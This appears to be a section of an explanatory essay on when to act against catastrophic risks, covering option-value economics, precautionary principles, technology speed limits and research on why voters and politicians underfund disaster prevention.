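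This argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. If people could restore the forest perfectly, they could clear it now and correct the mistake later. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that they would gain nothing by waiting if they could never find out what the forest was worth. The argument does not depend on dislike of risk, since the example uses plain averages.

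Economists first illustrated the idea with a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, notes that building the dam would permanently destroy the valley and use up money that cannot be recovered, which are both reasons to wait. With climate change, the two concerns conflict, because protecting the environment requires spending the money. Most measures against catastrophes involve the same conflict.

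### Why sunk costs favour waiting

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, put both kinds of irreversibility into one model. The harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably, and a government can at any time pay a sunk cost to end all emissions. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have it pay as soon as the harm avoided equals the cost. In the model, it should wait until the harm avoided is larger than the cost by a factor of

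γ / (γ − 1)

Here γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the harm fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4% and no trend in the harm, the factor is 1.4 if the harm typically changes by 10% a year, 2 if it changes by 20% and 3.7 if it changes by 40%. So when future harm is more uncertain, the case for action has to be stronger before a government commits the money.

Lasting damage has the opposite effect. At the same 4% discount rate, a pollutant that never decays justifies government action at half the yearly harm per unit required for one that decays by 4% a year.

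Pindyck later gave a simpler example with two decisions 40 years apart. Each time, society can spend 6% of its income to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 80%. There is an even chance that the gas is harmless, and people find out before the second decision. If half of the early emissions disappear in the meantime, spending now reduces the expected later loss by 4.5% of income, so waiting is better. If none disappear, spending now reduces the loss by more than 7%, so acting now is better.

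The example shows how much depends on whether damage lasts, but little about learning. If people had to make the second decision without learning anything new, early spending would still save 4.5% in the first case and more than 7% in the second, so they would make the same choices.

### A two-period example

A different example isolates the effect of learning. Suppose protection against a threat costs 10 and works perfectly. The threat is equally likely to cause a loss of 30 or to be harmless.

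- **Acting now** prevents an expected loss of 15 and costs 10, so it is worth 5.
- **Waiting to learn** means paying 10 only if the threat is severe. That gains 20 half the time, so it is worth 10.

Waiting is worth more because it avoids wasting 10 on a harmless threat. Now suppose there is a chance q that the answer comes too late for protection to work. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − q), and acting now is better if q is more than one half.

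For other numbers, write C for the cost, L for the loss and p for the chance that the threat is severe. If acting now is worthwhile at all, it is better than waiting when

q > C(1 − p) / (p(L − C))

The numerator is the money that acting now is expected to waste. The denominator is the expected gain from waiting if it is never too late to act. The table changes one feature of the example at a time, except in the third row, which changes both the loss and its probability.

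| Case | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 10(1 − q) | 50% |
| The loss is 300 | 140 | 145(1 − q) | 3% |
| The loss is 3,000 but has only a 1% chance | 20 | 29.9(1 − q) | 33% |
| People can recover 8 of the 10 if the threat is harmless | 9 | 10(1 − q) | 10% |
| The answer is right only 80% of the time | 5 | 7(1 − q) | 29% |
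| Protection has a 5% chance of causing the loss itself | 3.5 | 9.25(1 − q) | 62% |

When the possible loss is larger, even a small chance of acting too late is unacceptable. If the loss is also very unlikely, waiting regains much of its appeal, because early spending would nearly always prove unnecessary. The fourth row applies to measures with small sunk costs, such as grain reserves.

A long completion time can raise q. Suppose a severe disaster would come between 50 and 100 years from now, with every year equally likely, and people would need 30 years of study to learn whether the threat is real and when it would strike. A 20-year project started after the study would still be ready in time. For projects that take between 20 and 50 years, each extra year adds two percentage points to q. At 45 years, q is 50% and the two choices are equally good. At 50 years, q is 60% and waiting is worth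 only 4.

If the study could not reveal the date, waiting would be even less attractive, because people might spend the 10 on a project that would finish too late. Acting now would then be better if q were above one third.

People who know the last date when prevention can start can often avoid this dilemma by studying the threat until then and starting if they are still unsure. In the example, this plan is worth 10 if the answer arrives in time and 5 if it does not, so it is never worse than acting at once. The plan fails if the date is uncertain, and it becomes more expensive if the job grows with delay, as it does with an approaching asteroid.

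For a hazard with a constant rate, the risk of delay depends on what people are waiting for. Starting a project 30 years later means finishing it 30 years later, whether it takes a decade or ten millennia. At Yellowstone's low rate, waiting that long for research adds very little risk. But if people waited for signs of an approaching eruption, q would be close to 100%, because cooling would take far longer than the warning period.

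### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists use two measures of what waiting is worth, and often confuse them. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference:

- **Quasi-option value**, which comes from the work of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Michael Hanemann, is the value of learning if people have already decided to postpone.
- **The Dixit–Pindyck option value**, named after a 1994 book on investment by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is how much people gain from being able to postpone, compared with the best they could do if they had to choose now or never.

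In the two-period example, people who postponed without learning anything would still choose protection later, because it is worth 5 on average, but the chance q of being too late would reduce that value to 5(1 − q). The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus 5(1 − q). The Dixit–Pindyck value is the value of waiting with learning minus the 5 from acting now, or zero if the result is negative.

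| Chance of being too late | Waiting without learning | Waiting with learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, learning would still be useful to people who had postponed, but they should not have postponed, so a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify delay. Nor does a quasi-option value below 5 mean that people should act now. In the middle row it is only 3.75, but waiting is still better. Traeger shows that people have to add the quasi-option value to the value of the postponed project without learning, and then compare the total, here 7.5, with the value of acting now. The Dixit–Pindyck measure gives a simpler rule, which is to postpone whenever it is above zero.

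Few studies have measured either value in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but made much less difference than basic questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the lost chance to learn was worth more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the case.

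### When expected learning increases early effort

Expecting to learn more is not always a reason to keep more options open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed this by comparing people who have the same beliefs today but expect different amounts of information later.

When a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information can never make an irreversible step more attractive today, because people who have taken the step cannot use the information. Epstein also considered a planner who can turn any share of some farmland into roads but can never turn the roads back. Under his assumptions, a planner who expects to learn more about future needs paves the same amount of land or less than one who does not.

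People who expect better information later may spend either more or less today, even though spending seems like the irreversible choice because the money is gone.

Epstein's test is based on how the value of one more unit of the early choice changes with what people later believe. Information spreads those beliefs out, so someone who would otherwise have stayed at 50% may end up at 10% or 90%. If a graph of the unit's value against belief curves upwards, this spreading raises the unit's average value and people should choose more early on, while if it curves downwards, they should choose less.

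An extra hectare of farmland passes the test. The planner gains from having kept it if farms turn out to be more useful, and can still pave it if roads do. The graph is flat at zero and then rises, which counts as curving upwards.

Climate policy is harder to classify because, as Ulph and Ulph found in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. They then added learning to an existing climate model and found that, for most of the parameter values they tried, people who expect to learn more should cut emissions less today.

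One reason this can happen is that past emissions constrain people only if they later want to remove more carbon dioxide than they can. If they only wanted to emit less, they could still do so. The irreversibility of emissions therefore matters most if climate damage turns out to be much worse than expected.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined the conflict between emitting too much and investing too much in equipment that may prove useless. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which pollution is permanent. Without sunk costs, faster learning meant lower emissions at the start. With sunk costs, it could either lower or raise them. In another of Kolstad's models, cited by Ha-Duong, sunk investment mattered more than irreversible climate change, except for catastrophic effects, where early action matters most.

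Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines when the prospect of scientific progress should lead to earlier prevention. For one common way of describing preferences, it should do so if μ in the Ramsey formula is below 1, and should delay prevention if μ is above 1. Here μ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Freeman and Groom used 1.25 for Britain, and Pindyck cites financial evidence for values between 2 and 5, so in this model the prospect of learning would usually be a reason to do less now.

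In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) dispute the general lesson. They argue that conditions like these can prove that the prospect of learning more favours keeping options open, but that a case which fails the conditions is not thereby shown to be an exception. They think the real exceptions are special cases that rarely matter in practice.

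Ha-Duong also found a stronger case for early action. In his model, governments either cut emissions early or waited two decades, then set a long-term limit in 2020, when all uncertainty about damage disappeared. The risk of irreversible warming usually outweighed the risk of wasted investment, and the option value of early cuts was about half their extra cost.

These models have different results because they use different assumptions about how long damage lasts, how much of their spending people can recover and how bad the worst case is. They give no general reason to delay protection against a catastrophe. Epstein's all-or-nothing result applies more directly to a single irreversible intervention, such as drilling into a magma reservoir, where the chance of learning more is a reason to wait.

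### Why rare hazards teach so little

All these models assume that waiting brings useful knowledge. For rare hazards, simply watching what happens brings almost none.

Rougier and colleagues estimated that the worldwide return period of supereruptions is between 5,200 and 48,000 years. If the two ends of that range were the only possibilities and were equally likely, a century without an eruption would lower the probability of the shorter period from 50% to 49.6%. It would take almost 13,000 years without an eruption to lower it to 10%. A single eruption would immediately raise it from 50% to 90%.

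People learn the most from the disaster they were trying to prevent. Survivors can use what they learn to prepare for the next one, which is useful for pandemics because another may come within decades, but much less useful if the next disaster is thousands of years away. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and every surviving society has a history without an extinction, however large the risk was.

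A record without disasters puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If no disaster has happened in N years, the annual hazard rate could still be as high as about 3/N at the usual 95% confidence level. A century without a disaster is therefore consistent with a risk of about 3% a year, or one disaster every 33 years on average.

In the two-period example, protection is worthwhile if the chance of a severe threat is above one third. A quiet century that lowers the estimated chance from 50% to 49.6% would not change anyone's decision, so its quasi-option value would be zero.

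People learn much faster by studying causes and older evidence than by waiting for more disasters. Two short sets of telescope observations were enough to rule out a Moon impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had been given a 4% chance. Ice cores hold traces of eruptions from tens of thousands of years. A government that delays protection to learn more should therefore pay for the research that would settle the question and have some idea of when that research will finish.

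Research can take decades to reduce uncertainty. Scientists estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave the same range in its 2013 report. Pindyck noted in 2020 that the uncertainty had grown since the IPCC's 2007 report. The IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021, more than four decades after the 1979 estimate. Waiting for certainty would have delayed action for all of that time.

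People can learn some things only by trying them, but Hanemann (1985) observed in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever people did. When learning requires action, the case for a limited trial is stronger. The proposed drilling into magma at Krafla is one such trial. A trial like this is useful only if it resembles the full project closely enough and people can safely stop afterwards.

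### Sunstein's case for precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned some of these ideas into principles for regulators. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay now to keep the option of preventing it later, which would otherwise disappear. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, and it follows the logic of option value.

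*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that governments take special care to avoid the worst outcomes, for three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Second, politicians may delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Third, nobody knows the probabilities of some dangers, so governments cannot calculate the expected loss in the ordinary way.

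This second principle does not depend on learning, so it is better suited to rare hazards. In Pindyck's illustration, damage grows faster than temperature. If 2 °C of warming is certain, it costs 4% of income. A one-in-four chance of 8 °C has the same average warming but an expected cost of 10%, because 8 °C would destroy about 40% of income. Protection is worth more in the second case even if nobody ever learns more about the odds.

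Such principles work only if "irreversible" has a clear meaning. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes two more useful meanings, the loss of future flexibility and the loss of something unique. The extinction of a species can be irreversible in both senses.

The main objection to precaution is that precautions can also do permanent harm. Sunstein raises this objection against stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He accepts the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But a rule against any action that might be dangerous would often forbid both the risky activity and the regulation meant to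 stop it, leaving no permitted choice.

Many measures meant to prevent catastrophes carry risks of their own. Wells drilled to cool the magma under Yellowstone might trigger an eruption, and they would probably damage its geysers. Research on dangerous viruses may help to produce vaccines, but a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Solar geoengineering could prevent some irreversible warming, but stopping it suddenly could cause rapid warming, known as termination shock.

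If protection has a 5% chance of causing the disaster, acting now is better than waiting only if the chance of being too late exceeds 62%, compared with 50% for safe protection (see the last row of the earlier table). The threshold is higher because people who act before they know whether the threat is real take that 5% risk even when the threat is harmless. If protection has more than a one-in-six chance of causing the disaster, acting now is worse than doing nothing.

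The objection defeats precaution as an automatic rule, but it leaves Sunstein's narrower principles largely intact. Governments can apply them to the risks of a precaution as well as to the original threat. Doing so favours measures such as food reserves and asteroid surveys, which are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, over interventions that might.

### Slowing a technology to buy time

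Governments can sometimes slow a danger that people are creating while scientists study it, which they cannot do with a volcano. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that is irreversibly expanding a new technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm is more willing to take the risk than society is, because it either bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

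People can learn about the technology by using more of it (learning by doing), but this risks making a dangerous technology permanent. They can also learn by waiting, because some side effects take years to appear, but waiting delays any benefits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology can expand by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts it as new information arrives. The firm may not exceed the cap and pays nothing for staying below it.

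This policy provably gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it may have private bad news or may want to wait for more information. Because the firm likes the gamble more than society does, a delay that is good for the firm is also good for society. The regulator can therefore let it go slower without knowing why.

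A policy may look good at first but give the regulator a reason to abandon it later. A second proof shows that, among the policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit avoids this problem when the technology can take a finite number of levels.

Slower growth also gives people time to build protection, such as laws, vaccines or safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a bad technology can become a good one at a rate that falls or stays the same as the technology expands. Suppose, for example, that the rate is 5% a year at a small scale and 1% at a large scale. After twenty years, the chance that a bad technology has become good is 63% if it stayed small and 18% if it expanded at once. The speed limit keeps its advantages in this version, although the best limit will usually be different.

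The guarantee protects society against a firm with unknown information and motives, but a regulator that badly misjudges the danger will still set the wrong cap. The model also includes only one firm and one regulator, whereas in practice rival companies or countries may each fear falling behind if they slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

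The same reasoning could apply to solar geoengineering. If governments limited how much cooling they added each decade, scientists could look for side effects while the total was still small enough that a sudden stop would cause only modest warming. The limit would also delay the benefits, and that delay could be harmful if the planet were close to a dangerous threshold.

Koh and Sanguanmoo use AI companies as their main example, and note that many leading AI developers agree that society should buy time to develop protection. Writing in June 2026, they say a 2023 open letter's call to pause training of the most powerful AI systems seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further development had taught people a great deal.

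The second reason is stronger than the first. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 20% a year, three years would pass without one about half the time, so such a short period cannot show that going ahead was safe. What people learned from the newer systems is better evidence, because it bears directly on what the technology can do and how it fails. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for speed limits because nobody yet knows whether AI is safe.

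## Elections, budgets and spending on prevention

Elected officials may decline to fund a project even when it is well worth its cost. Suppose a mayor with a four-year term could build a wall against floods that have a return period of 100 years. The city would pay for the wall during the mayor's term, but there is a 96% chance that no such flood would come before the term ended. Without a flood, the wall would look like a waste of money. Even if a flood came and the wall held, nobody would see the damage it prevented, and any credit might go to a successor.

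Longer projects make the problem worse. If cooling the magma under Yellowstone took 16,000 years, one four-year term would cover 1/4,000 of the work. Even a leader who did not discount the future would face voters who had paid for the project and seen no benefit from it.

This account assumes that voters do not reward prevention, that politicians know this, and that elections therefore make politicians short-sighted. Political scientists have tested these assumptions, mostly by studying floods, storms and public works, and none holds in every case.

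### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up the relief and preparedness money it received in the three years before each election. Preparedness money included some prevention, such as flood-control works, along with firefighter training and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for national swings, so a county's usual party loyalty or a president's national popularity could not account for any link between spending and votes.

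Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, relief gained the party about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending brought no measurable gain, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain even a fifth as large as the one from relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

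Healy and Malhotra then tested why voters ignored preparedness spending. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one term, which suggests the reason was not confusion about which president deserved the credit. They also did not reward the largest projects, which should have been the easiest to notice. Simple impatience did not fit either, because relief spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years.

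Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it paid for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which is too little to test whether voters would reward preparedness spending that paid them directly.

Preparedness spending was also tiny, at between $0.53 and $1.59 per person in the three years before each election, excluding a firefighting programme that grew sharply after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The result is good evidence that small preparedness budgets win no votes, but weaker evidence that the same is true of a programme large enough for most people to have heard of it.

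### How $1 of preparedness became $15

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. They got there in three steps:

1. Where preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Dividing the first by the second gives $7.37 saved per extra dollar in a single cycle.
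3. Protection lasts longer than one cycle but wears out. With 6% wear a year and a discount rate of 4%, the value of the saving shrinks by a factor of about 1.48 every four years. Adding up all the later cycles gives 7.37/(1.48 − 1), or about $15.

The 0.105% in the first step is uncertain, and its 95% confidence range would put the final figure between about $3 and $27. Even the low end is a good return. The estimate also leaves out deaths and injuries, so it understates the full benefit of preparedness. But it is an average for past projects. Governments tend to build the most urgent defences first, so the next dollar spent would probably save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.

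Other estimates are similar. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15, and the US Chamber of Commerce has put the saving at $13.

These figures don't apply to very rare hazards. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95% of counties had at least one damaging event in the three years before any given election, so their defences were soon needed. About 86% of the $15 comes from damage prevented in the first twenty years. The chance of a supereruption anywhere in the world in twenty years is about 0.1%, and a defence against one could wear out and be replaced many times before it was needed. Its value depends on the hazard rate and the size of the loss, which are not in the record of American floods and storms.

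### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters may want spending on prevention even if it wins no votes. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, counting preparedness as part of prevention, and warned respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes. When people had to choose a priority, 69% picked prevention and 20% relief. Clear majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also picked prevention.

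These opinions were fairly firm. People who had read only the case for prevention rated it 0.80 as a priority, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who had also read ten arguments for relief still rated it 0.72. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30% of people brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief.

Gilens and colleagues also asked people to rate an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had refused to. Paying for prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as paying for relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

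That result is close to the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, but the survey's design favored prevention. Respondents knew almost nothing about the governor except the disaster budget. The survey also described prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that it works. Real voters have to judge whether a flood wall will hold, and they also weigh wages, crime and party loyalty.

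Real ballots offer some support. Gilens and colleagues found 11 measures on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. The sample is so small that one more defeat would have put preparedness slightly below average, and some of the votes followed recent disasters. Still, voters agreed to spend as much as $6 billion at a time, so their support is not limited to survey answers. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* overstates this evidence when it cites the referendums as proof that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention. Referendums do not involve candidates, and the result about candidates comes only from hypothetical governors.

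### Two readings of 48%

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Among people who received no further information, the median share for preparedness was 48%.

Bechtel and Mannino stress that the share of disaster spending respondents wanted for preparedness is significantly below half, and they try to explain why more people do not back long-term investment. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same result as broad support, because that share is far above what governments spend. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness received about 6% of federal disaster money, so the median respondent wanted eight times that share.

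The second reading is more convincing. Half is an arbitrary benchmark, since nobody knows the best division, whereas the gap between 48% and 6% is real and very large. But the question fixed the total at $100 million, so the answers show what mix people prefer but not how much they would pay. They also don't show whether the issue would affect how people vote.

Bechtel and Mannino also found that living through a disaster did not make people more willing to pay for preparedness, whether exposure was measured by their own reports or by official records of disasters in their county. Patience predicted support better. This is mildly encouraging for hazards like supereruptions, which no living person has experienced.

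### Can poor information explain the conflict?

Voters may want prevention but rarely hear about it. Reporters cover rescues and rebuilding, while a new drain or a revised building code gets little attention. The studies differ greatly in how much people knew when they made their choice:

| Study | What people knew | What they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Whatever they had picked up for themselves | Real votes for president | Reward for relief, none for preparedness |
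| Gilens and colleagues, referendums | The proposal on the ballot | Real votes on a project | 82% of measures passed |
| Gilens and colleagues, imaginary governor | What the governor spent, and the cost | Imaginary votes | Larger reward for prevention |
| Bechtel and Mannino | Half a page or less about disasters, with or without the savings from preparedness | How to divide $100 million | Knowing the savings added about $5 million to preparedness |

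People support prevention when they have the facts. Healy and Malhotra found a further hint of this in Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the vote moved 1.9% more towards the Democrats, who then held the presidency, in participating counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this.

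But a lack of information does not fully explain low support for spending on prevention. Bechtel and Mannino told one group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. This claim raised the average amount for preparedness only from about $44 million to $50 million. In a separate question about a dam that would save $20 million, cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from 6.3 to 6.8 out of 10.

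Spending on shared relief, such as clearing debris after a storm, also won no votes. This is even harder to blame on ignorance, because the crews are easy to see and the storm is in the news. The most likely explanation is that many people favour prevention but few choose a president because of it, while a cheque after a flood is memorable enough to change some votes. A good test would be to tell some voters before a real election what their leaders had spent on prevention, and then compare their votes with everyone else's.

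The two sides agree that a leader can probably spend a few dollars per person on preparedness without losing votes. Healy and Malhotra found no clear sign that voters punish this spending.

### What politicians think voters want

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022, summarised by the 2035 Initiative) found that state legislators think the public cares more about relief than about preparedness. When told what their state spent on each, members of the public wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. That would leave the balance between the two unchanged, so it shows strong support for preparedness but no preference for it over relief.

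The legislators seem to have misjudged public opinion, but they may be right about how people vote. If relief wins votes and preparedness does not, a politician who wants to stay in office has a reason to favour relief, whatever people say in surveys.

Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to affect their willingness to choose long-term projects. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada to choose between repairing a failing bridge within months, which would keep it open for ten years, and spending five years building a new one that would last at least sixty. Most chose the new bridge. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose it than those who thought voters look further ahead.

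This does not prove that beliefs about voters caused the choices, because politicians who like long-term projects may assume that voters agree with them. Nearly half of those surveyed leaned towards thinking that voters focus on the short term, and about a third leaned the other way.

After the first year, Sheffer and colleagues rewrote the question to stress the traffic jams and frustration that building a new bridge would cause. Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 points, and by a similar amount among politicians who answered both versions. The second version also described the repair as quicker, so the emphasis on disruption may not account for the whole drop.

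The date of the next election made no detectable difference, perhaps because Canadian local politicians usually win re-election. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, reviewed 57 papers on long-term policy and found mixed evidence on the effect of election dates. Some studies found that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, while one found that members of the US House were more likely to vote for environmental measures just before an election.

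### Swedish councillors and the cost of paying now

Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, surveyed 3,925 Swedish local councillors and focused on those in governing coalitions. One experiment let councillors admit to electoral motives without revealing them individually. They saw a list of possible drawbacks to a new bike path and said only how many would put them off. A randomly chosen half saw one extra drawback, that work would not start until after the next election. Their average count was 0.175 higher, so the delay put off about 17% of councillors. A software error prevented anyone from answering zero, which probably made the effect look smaller. The effect was more than three times as large among councillors who were unsure of staying in power as among those who felt safe.

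The same councillors thought that a party in great need of votes would be more likely to raise investment than to cut it. Spending records support this view. When a Swedish local government's chance of re-election fell from certain to fifty-fifty, its investment rose by 0.2 to 0.25% of the local economy. Voters can see a bike path or a bridge as soon as construction starts, long before its benefits have covered its cost.

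How the council would pay mattered more. Cronert and Nyman described a cleaner power plant that would be worth more than it cost. They told some councillors that it would require a temporary tax rise or spending cuts, and others that it would only postpone future tax cuts and spending increases. Support was about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, in the first group. The average councillor in that group leaned against the plant, even though its benefits would exceed its cost. Real budgets show a similar pattern. Councils invested between 7% and 17% more in years after a surplus than in years after a deficit, depending on how closely the comparison was matched. According to Ogami's review, when rich countries cut their budgets, they tend to cut roads and research more than schools and childcare, which bring benefits sooner.

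Swedish councillors rated wide support in the council and a low risk of cancellation by the next government as more important for a large investment than any benefit before the next election. They appeared to worry more about other politicians than about impatient voters. Politicians elsewhere may behave differently, because Sweden has a tradition of consensus and allows councils to borrow for investment.

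### Long party rule and the Turkish earthquake

In February 2023 an earthquake in southern Turkey killed more than 50,000 people, many of them in buildings that did not meet the country's standards. Karagul (2025), in *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences*, compared neighbourhoods on either side of municipal boundaries in the earthquake zone. The ground shakes about equally on both sides of a boundary, so a sudden change in destruction there points to a difference between the municipalities. Neighbourhoods where one party had run the municipality for more than 25 years suffered about 20% less destruction than adjacent ones where power was contested.

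Karagul argues that politicians in close contests are reluctant to enforce rules that cost voters money. According to Carnegie Endowment (2023), Turkey's parliament has passed more than twenty amnesties for unlicensed buildings since 1946, so builders can expect approval for unsafe work around election time.

The comparison accounts well for differences in shaking but less well for other differences between towns. A party may stay in power for 25 years because it governs well, and good government would then explain both its long tenure and the sturdier buildings. Richer towns may also have newer housing and more loyal voters. The result comes from a single earthquake in one country.

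The amnesties are also evidence against any simple lesson about long rule, because they continued while one party stayed in power nationally. Seven passed in two decades under the same ruling party, about one every three years, compared with roughly one every four years before that. Because the amnesties are national laws, they cannot by themselves explain a difference between neighbouring towns.

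Karagul's result seems to conflict with the Swedish one, where close contests were associated with more investment. Both could hold if electoral competition affects public works and rules differently. A new bridge attracts voters' attention, while a strict building code mostly raises their costs. Ogami cites research consistent with this explanation, which found higher petrol taxes in rich democracies with less electoral competition. The explanation is only a hypothesis, because Turkey and Sweden differ in many other ways. If it is right, close elections would encourage the building of visible flood walls and weaken the enforcement of building rules, even if both measures saved the same number of lives.

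### The prevention cycle

Disasters can briefly make prevention popular. In *The Prevention Cycle*, Heerma van Voss describes a boom and bust in which a crisis brings intense media coverage and a surge of spending, then attention fades and the money goes to other needs. He traces this pattern through counterterrorism after the September 2001 attacks, nuclear regulation after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and flood protection after Hurricane Katrina.

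Healy and Malhotra describe similar episodes. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger system of flood defences, due to be finished in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck before the system was finished. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller than those numbers suggest.

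Increased spending on one danger can also take money from another. As the US government shifted its focus to terrorism after 2001, its spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding the firefighting programme, fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles. The 2021 and 2023 surveys by Gilens and colleagues suggest the same loss of interest. As Covid-19 receded, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points, twice as much as support for relief, although most people still put prevention first.

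Some of the decline in spending is harmless. A finished levee needs less money than one under construction, and Heerma van Voss accepts that governments may also be learning to spend more efficiently. The decline is more dangerous for measures that must be kept up, such as pumps and inspections, than for cumulative ones. All three of his cases began with a famous disaster and a surge in spending, so they cannot show how often prevention grows steadily without such a start.

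In a simple model, the cycle is worst for rare hazards. Suppose each disaster pushes spending up to the same peak, and spending then halves every five years until the next disaster, which is a decay rate k of about 0.14 a year. If the hazard rate is λ, spending when the next disaster strikes averages λ/(λ + k) of the peak.

| Return period | Average spending when the next disaster strikes |
|---|---|
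| 10 years | 42% of the peak |
| 50 years | 13% |
| 100 years | 7% |
| 17,000 years | 0.04% |

The five-year figure is illustrative, but any steady decay gives the same pattern. Memory of the last disaster can keep flood defences in reasonable repair where floods come every decade, but it cannot sustain preparations for something as rare as a supereruption.

### From decades to centuries

All these studies cover years or decades. Healy and Malhotra looked at five elections, the imaginary Canadian bridge would last about sixty years, and the longest-ruling parties in Karagul's comparison had held office for a little over 25 years at her cut-off. Any claim about how voters and politicians would treat a project lasting centuries is an inference from much shorter cases.

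Some of these findings extend to very long-term projects better than others. Councillors who dislike a bike path that starts after the next election would have more reason to dislike a project that protects nobody until hundreds of elections later. Politicians should also worry more that a successor will cancel the work, because each century contains 25 four-year terms. Public support is harder to project, because most people who favour prevention in surveys could expect it to benefit them or their children, and none of these surveys asked about protecting people a thousand years from now.

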